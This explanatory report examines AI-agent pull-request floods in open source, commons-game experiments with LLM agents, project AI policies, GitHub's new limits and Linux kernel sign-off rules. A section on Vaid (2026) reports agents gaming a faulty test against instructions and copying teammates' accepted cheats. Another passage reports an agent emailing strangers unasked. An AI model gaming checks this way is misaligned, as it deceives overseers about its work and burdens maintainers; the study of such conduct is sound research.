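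Finding bugs before outsiders do could help even if the backlog is large. Stenberg expects that if curl hadn't asked Anthropic for a scan, other people would have found the same problems and reported them separately. One list of 45 findings is easier to manage than dozens of strangers reporting the same findings, some more than once. To run such scans regularly, a project needs money or a sponsor. It also needs enough maintainers to act on the results before someone else with the same tool reports them.

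## Do AI agents hold back when they share a resource with others?

If agents sent fewer or better pull requests when reviewers were busy, maintainers would have less reason to keep them out. The closest evidence on whether agents would hold back this way comes from laboratory games in which several language models draw on a shared resource. In 2024, most models used it up almost at once. Newer models do better when there is plenty for everyone, but they still tend to overuse a scarce resource, even though they have more reason to hold back in these games than in a review queue.

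### The fishing game

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of the same model fish in one lake. Each agent earns $1,000 per ton of fish, and its instructions are to get the best income it can over the long run. The lake holds up to 100 tons. A game lasts up to 12 months, and each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch.
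2. The program removes all the catches at once and tells everyone who caught what.
3. The agents talk in a group chat, where they can complain about each other or agree on a limit.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below five tons, the fishery collapses and the game is over.

If the lake has *S* tons and the agents catch *C*, the next month starts with 2(*S* − *C*) tons. The stock holds steady as long as the agents catch no more than half of it, which is 50 tons from a full lake, or 10 each. If they catch 12 tons each, the stock falls from 100 to 80 and then to 40, which is less than the 60 tons they try to catch in the third month. If they catch 20 tons each, an equal share of all the fish, they empty the lake in the first month. Each agent then earns $20,000, compared with $120,000 for a year of catching 10 tons a month, so even a selfish agent does better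 by holding back, provided the others do too.

Piatti and colleagues also ran two games with the same mathematics as the fishery but different stories, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river. Only five of the models they tested lasted a full year in any of the games. GPT-4o did best, surviving in 53% of runs. It kept the fishery going in all five runs, but the river in only two and the pasture in only one. A model that had worked out how to share a renewable resource should have done about equally well in all three games.

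Talking helped the agents limit their use. When the researchers removed the group chat from the four most successful models, overuse rose by about 22%. The researchers also tried telling each agent that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, which they call universalization. This added four months to the average survival time. The idea comes from moral philosophy ("What if everybody does that?"), but the message also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so some of the improvement may have come from their not having to calculate it.

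A selfish newcomer could undo much of this. The researchers let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added an agent told to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing game and found the same passes and failures for the models it retested. It also tested mixed groups. When all the agents were GPT-4o-mini, they took 20 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month. When one GPT-4o-mini agent played with four copies of DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, it overfished at first but cut back after the others objected, and the fishery lasted the full year. With three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents, the fishery collapsed before the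 first conversation could change how much they fished.

### Has restraint improved?

Newer models have done better in the easier games. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models from 2025 and 2026 in a fishery similar to the original, where each agent also needed at least seven units of fish a round to stay in the game. The fishery lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs, compared with an average of about 20% for the 2024 models in the original fishery. The comparison is rough because the rules and the mix of models differ, but the gap is large.

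Rehm also let agents write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under the results. This raised the share of runs in which the fishery survived to 85%. The share in which the fishery survived and no agent starved rose from 52.5% to 75%, but that gain was no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. When the lake couldn't feed all five agents, the fishery lasted in only 20% of runs without laws and 25% with them.

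The agents in Rehm's fishery could talk to each other. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removed communication from GovSim and tested Qwen3.5, a recent open-weight model. With an ordinary reasoning prompt, its agents lasted an average of about 5.6 of the 12 rounds in the fishery (46.5%) and 1.4 in the pollution game (11.7%). One way of prompting agents to work out what the others intended cut survival in the fishery to about 3.5 rounds (29%), because an agent that expects others to take a lot has a reason to take it first.

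Average survival across the three games rose from 26.5% to 85.2% with a different prompt, which told each agent to work out whether the group had to divide the resource and then to take only its own share. Survival stayed about as high when agents couldn't see what the others had taken before. So agents can hold back without talking to or watching each other, but this model seldom did so without being told to.

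Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, got better results without conversation. Five of the six models in the main comparison survived every run when all four agents had equal power. But an agent gave up only a quarter of a point for each $3 it left in the pool, because taking the $3 earned it one point and leaving it there earned all four agents three-quarters of a point each. In GovSim, an agent that holds back gives up the whole value of the fish it leaves that month.

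Borah then let one agent move last, after seeing what the others had taken. Average survival across the six models fell from 90% to 47% when that agent had the same limit as the others, and to 23% when it could take everything left. GPT-5 survived every run with the limit and none without it, which suggests that a limit can sometimes prevent collapse when an agent's own restraint doesn't.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes the game most like a review queue. Four agents share a reserve of electricity, and each is instructed to keep its own power on. They can see the reserve and know that heavy use will shrink it, but they can't talk or see each other's withdrawals. Together they need 11 kilowatt-hours a round from it, and the researchers varied how fast it refilled.

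When the reserve could refill by at least 11 a round, models from OpenAI, Google and xAI all kept it healthy. When it could refill by at most about 9.2, they asked for an average of 1.21 times that amount over the first 12 rounds, or about 11, which was their full need. They showed little sign of restraint, although they could have switched off some of their appliances. The reserve refills more slowly once it is less than half full, so the agents soon made their own later shortages worse.

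Hardin's herdsmen ruin the pasture because each one gains by overgrazing it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that self-interested users who gave enough weight to the future would have preserved this reserve even without cooperating. The agents behaved more like impatient users, a mistake that harmed the agents themselves as well.

Many of the newer models in these games are small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and stronger models might plan further ahead. In Rehm's harshest fishery, turning on extended reasoning raised the number of runs without starvation from 1 to 11 out of 40. But the agents achieved this by voting to remove members of the group, so the improvement is not clear evidence of restraint.

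### Whether a rule survives a bad example

An agent that follows a rule when working alone may stop following it after seeing other agents break it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. Cheating meant making the faulty test pass anyway.

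Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated.

Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest agent warned the team in the chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbors, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case in which agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent proofs in a shared library.

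These rates depend heavily on the model and the task. Most of Vaid's experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating was also the only way to pass the task, while an agent fixing a real bug can usually pass the tests honestly.

### How a review queue differs

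| | Fishing game | Energy game | Agent opening a pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows how much is left | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Knows what others take | Yes, after each round | No | Only if it looks |
| Can talk to the others | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Suffers if the resource runs out | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Instructions | Earn the most over the long run | Keep its own power on | Do the operator's task |
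| How the resource recovers | Remaining fish double | Fastest when half full | Reviewers have new hours each week |

An agent could count a project's open pull requests, which are public, but it can't look up how many hours reviewers have left this week. Like many people who submit slop, the agent also usually has no stake in the project, whereas a fishing agent that empties the lake earns nothing afterwards. If agents overuse a scarce resource that they will need themselves, self-interest is unlikely to make them conserve a stranger's time.

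The games may exaggerate how much a single agent would take, because their players have instructions to pursue income or supplies round after round. An agent with instructions to fix one bug has no reason to send forty patches. But a public project, unlike the games, has no fixed number of participants, so agents can flood it even if each one sends very little. Five agents can safely take 10 tons of fish each from a full 100-ton lake, while 500 agents taking one ton each would need five times as much as it holds.

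Restraint in a review queue also requires judging quality, whereas agents sharing a fishery only have to take less. Pull requests vary in quality, and a project may want every good one. A considerate agent would therefore test its patch, check for duplicates and submit it only if it was likely to be worth a reviewer's time. None of the fishing or energy games measures that kind of judgment.

The survival rates therefore don't carry over to open source, but the effects of instructions may. In a separate test, Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would remove them from a fishery that couldn't feed everyone. They voted for it 34% of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, while adding one that told them to act in their own interest cut it to 2.5%. The wording of an operator's instructions could similarly affect how many patches an agent sends.

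However, operators may learn to prefer selfish instructions. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had models write strategies for users who wanted either a selfish agent or one that served the group, then simulated users copying whoever earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and users collectively earned less. If operators whose agents send the most patches get the most merges, others may copy them too.

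Vaid's results could carry over to open source because a project's history is a shared record of accepted and rejected work. An agent that finds a merged patch with a weakened test might weaken tests in its own patches. Closing a bad pull request may not prevent such copying, since the request usually stays visible. Vaid hasn't tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

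### Testing agents on a review queue

A direct test could simulate a project that can review 30 pull requests a week and give each of 60 agents five patches it could submit. The researchers would know in advance which patches were worth merging. They would show the length of the queue and the number of reviews available to a random half of the agents, but not the other half. They would also vary the operator's instructions, rewarding some agents for every merge and asking others to submit only patches that would benefit the project.

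The main results would be how many patches the agents sent, how many of those deserved a review, and how long good patches waited. If agents that saw a full queue sent only their best work, a project could reduce the flood by publishing its reviewer capacity. If they held back only when their operators asked them to, the project would have to rely on limits. Showing agents the queue might even backfire if they responded to a long one by submitting sooner. Adding a bad patch to the project's history, marked as merged in some runs and rejected in others, would test whether agents copy it.

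A real project could try part of this by posting the same figures in its contribution guide during randomly chosen weeks. Agents sometimes follow notes in these guides, as the robot emojis at awesome-mcp-servers showed. The project would have to compare total submissions in weeks with and without the figures, because an agent that reads the note and decides not to submit leaves no trace.

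## Which rules have projects made, and do they work?

Most popular projects have no written rules about AI. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched 2,000 of the most-starred active repositories on GitHub and found a policy for contributors in 245 of them, about one in eight. They checked contribution guides, policy files and instruction files for coding agents, so they would have missed rules published only on a project's website. They also added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organizations, including the Linux kernel and LLVM, for a total of 281.

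The rules are also very new. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 AI policies kept in their own files. Maintainers created 8 of these files in 2025 and 84 in 2026, and had already revised about half of them.

### What the policies require

Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code and 14.9% forbid it. Fifteen policies, including the one for the programming language Zig, forbid AI for every kind of contribution. Projects that permit AI usually set conditions. About two-thirds of the policies (67.3%) require a high level of human involvement, meaning the contributor must understand, check or test the work, or be able to answer questions about it. Nearly half (48.8%) require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 43.4% make them responsible for what they submit.

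Projects are stricter about AI use in conversation than in code. 27.8% of the policies prohibit AI-written comments and replies, and only 13.9% explicitly permit them. More than two-thirds have no guidance on using AI for bug reports and security reports, although such reports overwhelmed curl and the Linux security list.

The disclosure rules conflict, so someone who follows one project's rules can easily break another's. The maintainers of RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, want a line in every commit naming the AI tool. The maintainers of requests, a Python package for fetching web pages, tell contributors to remove any line that credits an AI as co-author. Godot's maintainers presume that a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial.

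There is little sign that open source projects are turning against AI. An earlier study by the same researchers found that 78% of 118 policies were permissive. The share was 83.3% in the larger sample, but that sample includes different projects, so the rise may not be meaningful. Chiang (2026), in *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口*, cites a website tracking such policies, which listed 221 projects in November 2026. Only 24 of them, or 11%, banned AI-generated contributions.

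Hora and colleagues also counted 188 measures against slop. Closing bad pull requests with little or no review was the most common (91), followed by banning users (39) and forbidding autonomous agents (26). Rarer measures included restricting new contributors (9), requiring approval before a pull request (6) and limiting how many a person may open (3). Bans on autonomous agents make up 13.8% of the measures but appear in about 9% of the policies.

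Some maintainers address the agents directly. In their guide, the maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, tell any fully autonomous agent to "EXCLUDE llama.cpp from your list of contribution targets". Like the note at awesome-mcp-servers, this instruction takes no effort but works only if agents read it. The maintainers of requests also ban accounts that send pull requests in bulk, "whether they belong to a human or not". That rule is easier to enforce than a ban on unsupervised agents.

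Enforcement still takes up maintainers' time. Of the closed pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected, maintainers closed 90%, bots closed 5.9%, and the contributors closed the rest.

### How the rules compare with Ostrom's principles

Baltes and colleagues turn each of Ostrom's eight design principles into a proposal for software projects, but don't assess how many projects already follow them. The table's last column is a rough judgment based on the written policies and what individual projects have done.

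| Ostrom's principle | Proposal by Baltes and colleagues | Do projects follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | State what evidence a contribution must include before anyone reviews it | Partly: most policies require human checking, which is hard to prove |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Ask for more evidence when a change is risky or reviewers are short of time | Partly: rules differ between projects, but few projects measure review effort |
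| Collective choice | Let contributors and reviewers set the rules together | For regular contributors, but not for strangers |
| Monitoring | Show reviewers the evidence and check that the tests can catch errors | Weakly: nobody can verify disclosure |
| Graduated sanctions | Return incomplete work first, and restrict repeat offenders later | Rarely: most measures are closures and bans |
| Conflict resolution | Let a designated maintainer hear appeals | Rarely |
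| Recognized right to organize | Have platforms and employers support the project's rules | Increasingly, since GitHub's changes in 2026 |
| Nested governance | Have foundations, toolmakers and educators deal with causes outside the project | Hardly at all |

In a fishery, a boundary determines who may fish. Baltes and colleagues changed the principle about boundaries so that it covers what a submission has to contain, whoever sends it. For example, a bug fix should come with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code, and a computer can check both. This keeps the project open to strangers and doesn't depend on detecting AI. But it gives up an advantage of Ostrom's communities, whose members knew each other and would need the fishery again next year.

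Collective choice works reasonably well among people who are already involved. In June 2026, the developers of Airflow, a program for scheduling data-processing jobs, debated a proposal to ban agents from opening pull requests but still allow AI-generated code (Apache Airflow mailing list, 2026). One participant favored some flexibility. However, the strangers whose submissions prompted the debate were presumably not on the mailing list.

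Graduated sanctions have a similar problem. The maintainers of oxc, a set of JavaScript tools, close low-quality AI submissions and ban people who keep sending them. A light first penalty gives someone who made an honest mistake a chance to do better, but many accounts send only one bad pull request and so never face a ban.

An appeals process might not take much work to run. In Raskin and colleagues' data, only about 73 contributors protested when a maintainer flagged or closed their pull request, or about one per affected repository over two years. More would presumably object if they had a place to do it. The Electron project, which makes a toolkit for building desktop programs, already invites people to resubmit pull requests that its bot closed by mistake.

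### What maintainers are willing to try

To find out which remedies maintainers favor, Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers, listed 11 strategies, and asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" and the researchers' estimate of the effort each strategy requires.

| Strategy | Effort | Likely to adopt |
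|---|---|---|
| Tighten automatic tests and checks | Low | 73% |
| Close submissions with obvious red flags unread | Low | 71% |
| Make contributors show that they understand the change | Medium | 67% |
| Require disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Ask about plans or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fit the AI policy to the project's mission | Medium | 60% |
| Flag risky submissions, for example by account age | Medium | 58% |
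| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judge the contributor's intent before the code | High | 43% |
| Require a verified identity or an endorsement | High | 39% |
| Spread the sorting of submissions among more people | High | 34% |

These figures measure whether respondents are willing to adopt a strategy, not whether it works. Every high-effort strategy has the support of less than half of respondents, while every other strategy has the support of more than half. People with no spare time naturally prefer rules that take little time to introduce, but those rules aren't necessarily effective. Disclosure, for example, has 63% support, yet few of the contributors whose contributions were labeled slop had disclosed their use of AI.

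The evidence for automatic checks is better. Chiang reports that curl had no trouble with pull requests even while bad security reports were overwhelming it, because nobody at curl has to look at a pull request until it passes all 200 of the project's automatic jobs. A project with few tests can't copy this, and a patch that passes every test can still be pointless.

Asking contributors to show that they understand their change may be getting less useful, because an agent can write an explanation with almost no effort. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Andrew Lamb of Apache DataFusion reports often receiving what look like unedited AI replies within minutes of commenting on a pull request. A live conversation would be harder to fake, but it would take up the maintainer's time too.

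### How much slop a ban could stop

Banning accounts could have stopped at most 40% of the 1,786 flagged pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' data. Those pull requests came from 1,074 accounts. If all 76 affected projects had shared one ban list and added each account as soon as its first flagged pull request arrived, they would have blocked 712 pull requests but still received the first one from each account.

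Projects usually ban people only from their own repositories, which stops fewer pull requests than a shared ban list would. The average affected repository had flagged pull requests from 15.88 accounts, which makes about 1,207 pairs of an account and a repository. The first flagged pull request in each pair would have got through before a ban, so separate bans could have stopped at most 579 of the flagged pull requests, or 32%. Sharing the list would have stopped only about 133 more. Ghostty, a terminal program, already publishes a list of people it has denounced for sending slop, partly so that other projects can use it.

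The benefit of banning accounts after their first flagged pull request varies a lot between projects. Hugging Face's transformers library had 454 flagged pull requests from 298 accounts, so instant bans could have stopped 156 of them (34%). The Python package click had 291 from 256 accounts, so bans could have stopped only 35 (12%).

Real bans would directly stop less than 40% of labeled slop, because some people send several pull requests before anyone reads the first, and a banned user can open a new account. The 40% doesn't count two other benefits, though. Bans also block later submissions that maintainers would have closed without labeling, and they may discourage other people. Banning is still worthwhile for the worst offenders. One account sent 52 flagged pull requests, and blocking it after the first would have spared reviewers the other 51.

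### GitHub's new controls

Projects can enforce some rules only if their platform provides the tools. By February 2026, according to Chiang, maintainers on GitHub could turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, the people a project has given permission to change its code. In April, GitHub (2026) began showing each contributor's role in the list of pull requests, so maintainers can see which contributors are new before reading their pull requests.

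The main change came on June 17, when GitHub (2026) let projects limit how many pull requests a person without write access (permission to change the code directly) can have open at once. Someone who reaches the limit has to close one or wait for a maintainer to deal with one before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Pull requests that an agent opens for a user count toward that user's limit.

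GitHub has extended the system several times. Since June 29, projects have been able to let only collaborators open issues. In August, GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) announced that an organization could set one limit for all its repositories. Since October 28, projects have been able to automatically exempt people whose accounts are old enough or who have had enough pull requests merged there.

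Despite its title, GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* has no before-and-after figures for the limits. It compares only the number of pull requests merged across GitHub each month, which rose from about 25 million in January 2023 to more than 90 million now. This reflects growth in activity but doesn't measure slop or the effect of the limits. GitHub probably published the post within twelve days of introducing the limits, because the post describes a restriction on issues, which GitHub released on June 29, as still in development. Any figures on the limits would therefore have covered a very short period.

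The post quotes people from three projects that welcomed the change. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT said, "It's helped us want to review pull requests again." Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a program for installing software, said the limit lets the project keep accepting outside work at a level its maintainers can handle. GitHub chose these comments to promote its own feature, so they show that some maintainers like it, but not how well it works in general.

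The limit applies only to pull requests that are open at the same time, so someone whose work is rejected quickly can keep sending more. If maintainers closed each one after six and a half hours, the typical time for pull requests labeled as slop, an account with a limit of three could send about 11 a day. The limit restricts people much more when reviews take weeks.

A limit on open pull requests also does nothing about agents that send only a few to each project. In July 2026 the developers of MapServer, a program for publishing maps online, discussed a limit of three in *Limit open pull requests from users without write access* (2026). One of them supported the number with the words "your guess is as good as mine". The next day, in the same discussion, another developer wanted to close three pull requests from an account that described itself as an agent on its first task. The limit would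 have allowed all three. MapServer's ban on unattended agents gave the maintainers a reason to close them, but someone had to notice the account's profile first.

GitHub says it is exploring controls for people who send pull requests to hundreds of repositories. These controls could catch an agent like Kai Gritun, which sent about one pull request to each project.

### What happened at Apache DataFusion

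The most detailed account of several measures working together comes from DataFusion. Lamb used to believe that anyone who cared enough to learn the project and write a patch deserved a review, and gave newcomers priority because the project needed more people to write code.

This stopped working as the backlog grew toward 500 open pull requests in the fall of 2026. Lamb was taking weeks to reply to established contributors, and larger projects, such as improving the order in which DataFusion combines tables, were progressing more slowly than Lamb wanted. The surge also overloaded the computers that run the project's automatic tests, and on some days a test waited more than seven hours to start.

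The maintainers made four changes:

1. After a community discussion, they limited contributors without write access to three open pull requests, not counting drafts.
2. They changed the AI policy to ask agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, and began closing unsupervised ones sooner.
3. They closed pull requests from accounts labeled "Prolific Author" much more readily if the contributors ignored review comments or answered with unedited AI output.
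4. They moved the automatic tests to contributors' own copies of the project, where the tests use the contributors' allowance of computing time instead of the project's.

Moving the tests has had the clearest result, cutting the wait from hours to minutes. Testing a pull request now uses the allowance of the account that opened it, so a person who sends 50 patches uses up their own allowance and doesn't delay anyone else's tests. Projects can't move human review to contributors in the same way.

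The limit was in place by October 19, but on December 1 Lamb wrote that the number of open pull requests was still climbing and that this was unlikely to change. The limit may have slowed the growth, but there is no similar project without a limit to compare with. A limit per person also can't control the total when the number of people is rising, and DataFusion was getting many more first-time contributors each month.

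A project can still do well while its backlog grows if maintainers spend their time on the best submissions and ignore the rest. Lamb now first reviews work from people who use DataFusion, then prioritizes previous contributors, pull requests that other contributors have approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable record.

Lamb also asks for changes much more often, and gives examples where this improved the code. After several rounds of review, one pull request shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 and became much easier to understand. In another case, maintainers stopped merging a series of small patches that kept introducing wrong results and began work on a proper design. Careful review is still valuable, but it takes as much of maintainers' scarce time as before. Lamb writes that other maintainers increasingly seem to approve pull requests just because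 a coding agent has approved them.

### What restrictions cost newcomers

Three of Lamb's four priorities favor people who already have a record or know other contributors. Lamb admits this creates a chicken-and-egg problem for newcomers, but is confident that motivated ones will find a way. Lamb also thinks open source has become less valuable as a place to learn, because AI tools can teach programming and respond faster than an overworked maintainer. But a future maintainer also has to learn why a project works the way it does and gain the trust of the people who run it.

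Giving priority to contributors who use the software is more promising. A newcomer with no record can still depend on DataFusion at work, and so have a stake in the project and know which problems matter. Maintainers would still need a way to tell who really uses the software, such as asking contributors to describe the problem as it occurs in their own setting.

Five months after announcing that tldraw would automatically close outside pull requests, its creator, Steve Ruiz, restated the policy, Latent Space reports. The article argues that outside patches lose their value once a project's own agents can write the code. Maintainers may gain more from a good description of a problem than from a stranger's solution to it. If so, the project loses little code by closing pull requests, but it still needs another way to meet people who might one day maintain it.

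Issues could give outsiders a way to contribute. The maintainers of PocketBase, a database program, accept pull requests only from existing collaborators but invite everyone else to open an issue or discussion with a link to their own version of the code. Chiang worries that GitHub also lets projects close off issues, because they are the main way for people who don't write code to report a problem.

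Banning contributions from newcomers excludes many people as well as agents. In October 2025, the developers of Wagtail, a website management system, thought that one in every two or three pull requests from new contributors came from an agent, according to *Open source maintenance, new contributors, and AI agents* (Colas, 2025). If that estimate was right, a ban would have rejected one or two human pull requests for every agent's.

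Partial restrictions keep more of those people. Godot's maintainers require anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests to get permission for new features and major rewrites, but newcomers can still fix bugs and improve documentation. The maintainers of Mypy, a tool that checks Python code, close pull requests from newcomers if AI wrote most of the code with little human input. In *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy*, Jake suggested barring first-time contributors to SciPy, a scientific computing library, from using AI to write code, but worried about putting off valuable newcomers. Another participant preferred to reject low-effort work from anyone, whether or not they used AI.

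Shutting out strangers doesn't make a project secure either, as Chiang argues in the English version of the column, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (2026). In two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the malicious versions came from developer accounts that projects already trusted. Chiang thinks projects need more people to review code and better control over who can publish it. Both will be harder for a project that loses its supply of new maintainers.

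A platform can also ban the use of AI and still welcome newcomers who write their own code. Raskin and colleagues report that Codeberg, another site that hosts open-source projects, recently changed its terms of service to ban contributions generated by language models. A site-wide rule saves each project from writing its own, but it also takes the choice away from projects that would accept AI-assisted work, as most projects with written policies do. Someone also still has to recognize the generated code.

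The developers of ESLint, a program that finds problems in JavaScript code, found that part too hard. In 2022 they began paying outsiders for useful contributions, at first from a pool of $1,000 a month and later from 10% of the project's monthly income. By the end of 2025 they had paid $51,180, including $24,680 that year. Most first-time contributors hadn't known about the money, but it encouraged people to come back, and some of them eventually joined the team.

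When AI-generated pull requests increased in 2025, ESLint's developers decided not to pay for them. To decide who should be paid, they asked contributors to disclose their use of AI. Not all of them did, and as models improved, AI-generated pull requests became harder to tell from others. Other people then began searching the payment reports for suspected AI users and sending warnings to Nicholas Zakas, who created ESLint. Zakas writes that this "took the joy out of the contributor pool". ESLint's AI policy still allows AI-generated pull requests, but only for issues that the team has already accepted.

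The team ended the payments on November 13, 2026. According to ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026), the developers were tired of investigating who had written what, and cost was not the reason. Outsiders can still contribute without pay, but the project has lost a program that helped it find several of its current team members. Zakas doesn't yet know whether people who contribute with AI will become as dedicated as earlier contributors.

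## Who answers for what an agent submits?

Working out who wrote what wore out ESLint's developers. Projects can avoid that problem by making whoever submits a contribution responsible for all of it. Of the AI policies that Hora and colleagues studied, 43.4% do this, and the rest don't address responsibility. Mastodon, a program for running social networks, has one of the firmest rules, which makes the human contributor "the sole party responsible". Such a rule works when maintainers know who the contributor is and the contributor cares what they think, but neither may be true when an agent runs unattended.

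### The chain behind a pull request

An agent's pull request usually involves four parties: the operator, the maker of the agent software (such as OpenClaw), the company that supplies the model (such as Anthropic or OpenAI), and the platform that hosts the account (usually GitHub).

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | What it owes maintainers now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The instructions and the agent's logs | The whole agent | Responsibility for the submission, under many projects' rules |
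| Maker of the agent software | Little, if the agent runs on the operator's machine | Only agents that it hosts, though it sets the defaults for all | Almost nothing |
| Model company | Requests to its own models | A single request, or the customer's access | Almost nothing |
| Hosting platform | The account's activity across projects, and its login records | The account | Enforcement of its own terms |

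Responsibility should start with the operator, who can see and stop more of what an agent does than anyone else. A model company might see an agent's instructions, but a request to fix a bug in a public project looks much the same whether it comes from the project's maintainer or a stranger. If the operator runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the model company sees nothing. GitHub can see that an account has written to 95 projects in two weeks, but not what the operator told the agent to do.

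People also tend to blame the wrong party. After an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 emailed strangers under the model's name, some who complained thought Anthropic had sent the messages. Anthropic had supplied the model but had no part in running the agent.

### Human sign-off in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel has the best-developed version of the rule that submitters are responsible for what they submit. Every patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit the code under its license. According to *AI Coding Assistants* in the kernel documentation, AI agents must not add this line because only humans can legally make that certification. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, check that its license is compatible, sign the patch and take full responsibility for it.

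The certificate covers where the code came from but not whether it works. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* therefore adds that contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject the work without a detailed review. Maintainers can also ask for extra testing, review generated code after human work, or suggest a better prompt instead of correcting the code. They can judge a submission by whether the submitter can answer questions about it, without having to prove that AI wrote it.

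The rules also include instructions for AI assistants that look for bugs. An assistant should try to reproduce any nontrivial bug, write a fix, test it, and state plainly what it couldn't test. It must then leave the result for a person to review, and "must never send anything itself". These rules allow an agent to do nearly all the work but prohibit fully autonomous submissions.

For part of 2026, the kernel project also required contributors to say when they had used AI. At first, they had to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and the exact model version. In July, Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that the longer form gave AI companies free advertising. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, was nervous about applying the change without a consensus. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, also asked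 whether it would satisfy a maintainer who was removing the lines from patches altogether.

Developers disagreed about whether the tag was useful. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, defended it on the Linux kernel mailing list as a signal that a patch needed a different kind of review. If someone lied about using AI, he wrote, "that's on them". In a message that Stoakes (2026) quotes, Vlastimil Babka answered a similar argument by saying that nobody could enforce the rule, since people can deny using AI.

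The numbers supported Babka's argument. *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (Linux Stans, 2026) reports that 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle, about 10%, carried the tag. At a meeting of about 30 kernel developers in Prague that October, one maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others didn't disclose their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash. If AI had helped with only half of the changes, about 44% of the untagged ones would still have involved AI, so reviewers could infer very little from a missing tag.

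Those at the meeting agreed to drop the tag, and contributors are no longer asked to use it under the kernel's current guidance. Kroah-Hartman had also come to support removing it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Contributors still have to sign off on their patches, and maintainers still want to know how a patch was made, preferably from its cover letter. Torvalds argued that contributors should understand what they submit, whatever tools they use.

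The kernel project has in effect given up on labels but still holds contributors responsible for their patches, which seems the right choice. A false label is hard to detect, but maintainers can tell in the first exchange if a contributor can't explain a patch. The sign-off is only a line of text, though, and an agent could type one. Maintainers can rely on it mainly because most kernel developers come back with more patches and want to be trusted.

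### When the operator has nothing to lose

A stranger with a new account has no reputation to protect. Suppose an operator spends ten minutes setting up an account, and the agent sends 20 pull requests from it before a maintainer bans it. If each pull request takes half an hour to review, the account has used up ten hours of other people's time. Banning it after the first pull request would reduce that to half an hour, but the operator could spend another ten minutes setting up a new account and repeat the process as often as they liked.

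A ban therefore falls hardest on the people who need it least. A regular contributor who loses an account loses years of visible work and colleagues' trust, while the operator of a disposable account loses ten minutes. An unattended agent may even keep going after a ban without its operator noticing.

Two cases from the winter of 2025–26 show how much accountability depends on whether the operator is known. The first involved AI Village, a project in which the nonprofit Sage gives several agents computers, email accounts and an open-ended goal. On Christmas Day 2025 the goal was to do random acts of kindness, and Claude Opus 4.5 sent thank-you emails to three well-known designers of programming languages (Anders Hejlsberg, Guido van Rossum and Rob Pike). In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) worked out that the agent found Pike's address by adding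 ".patch" to the web address of a change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email.

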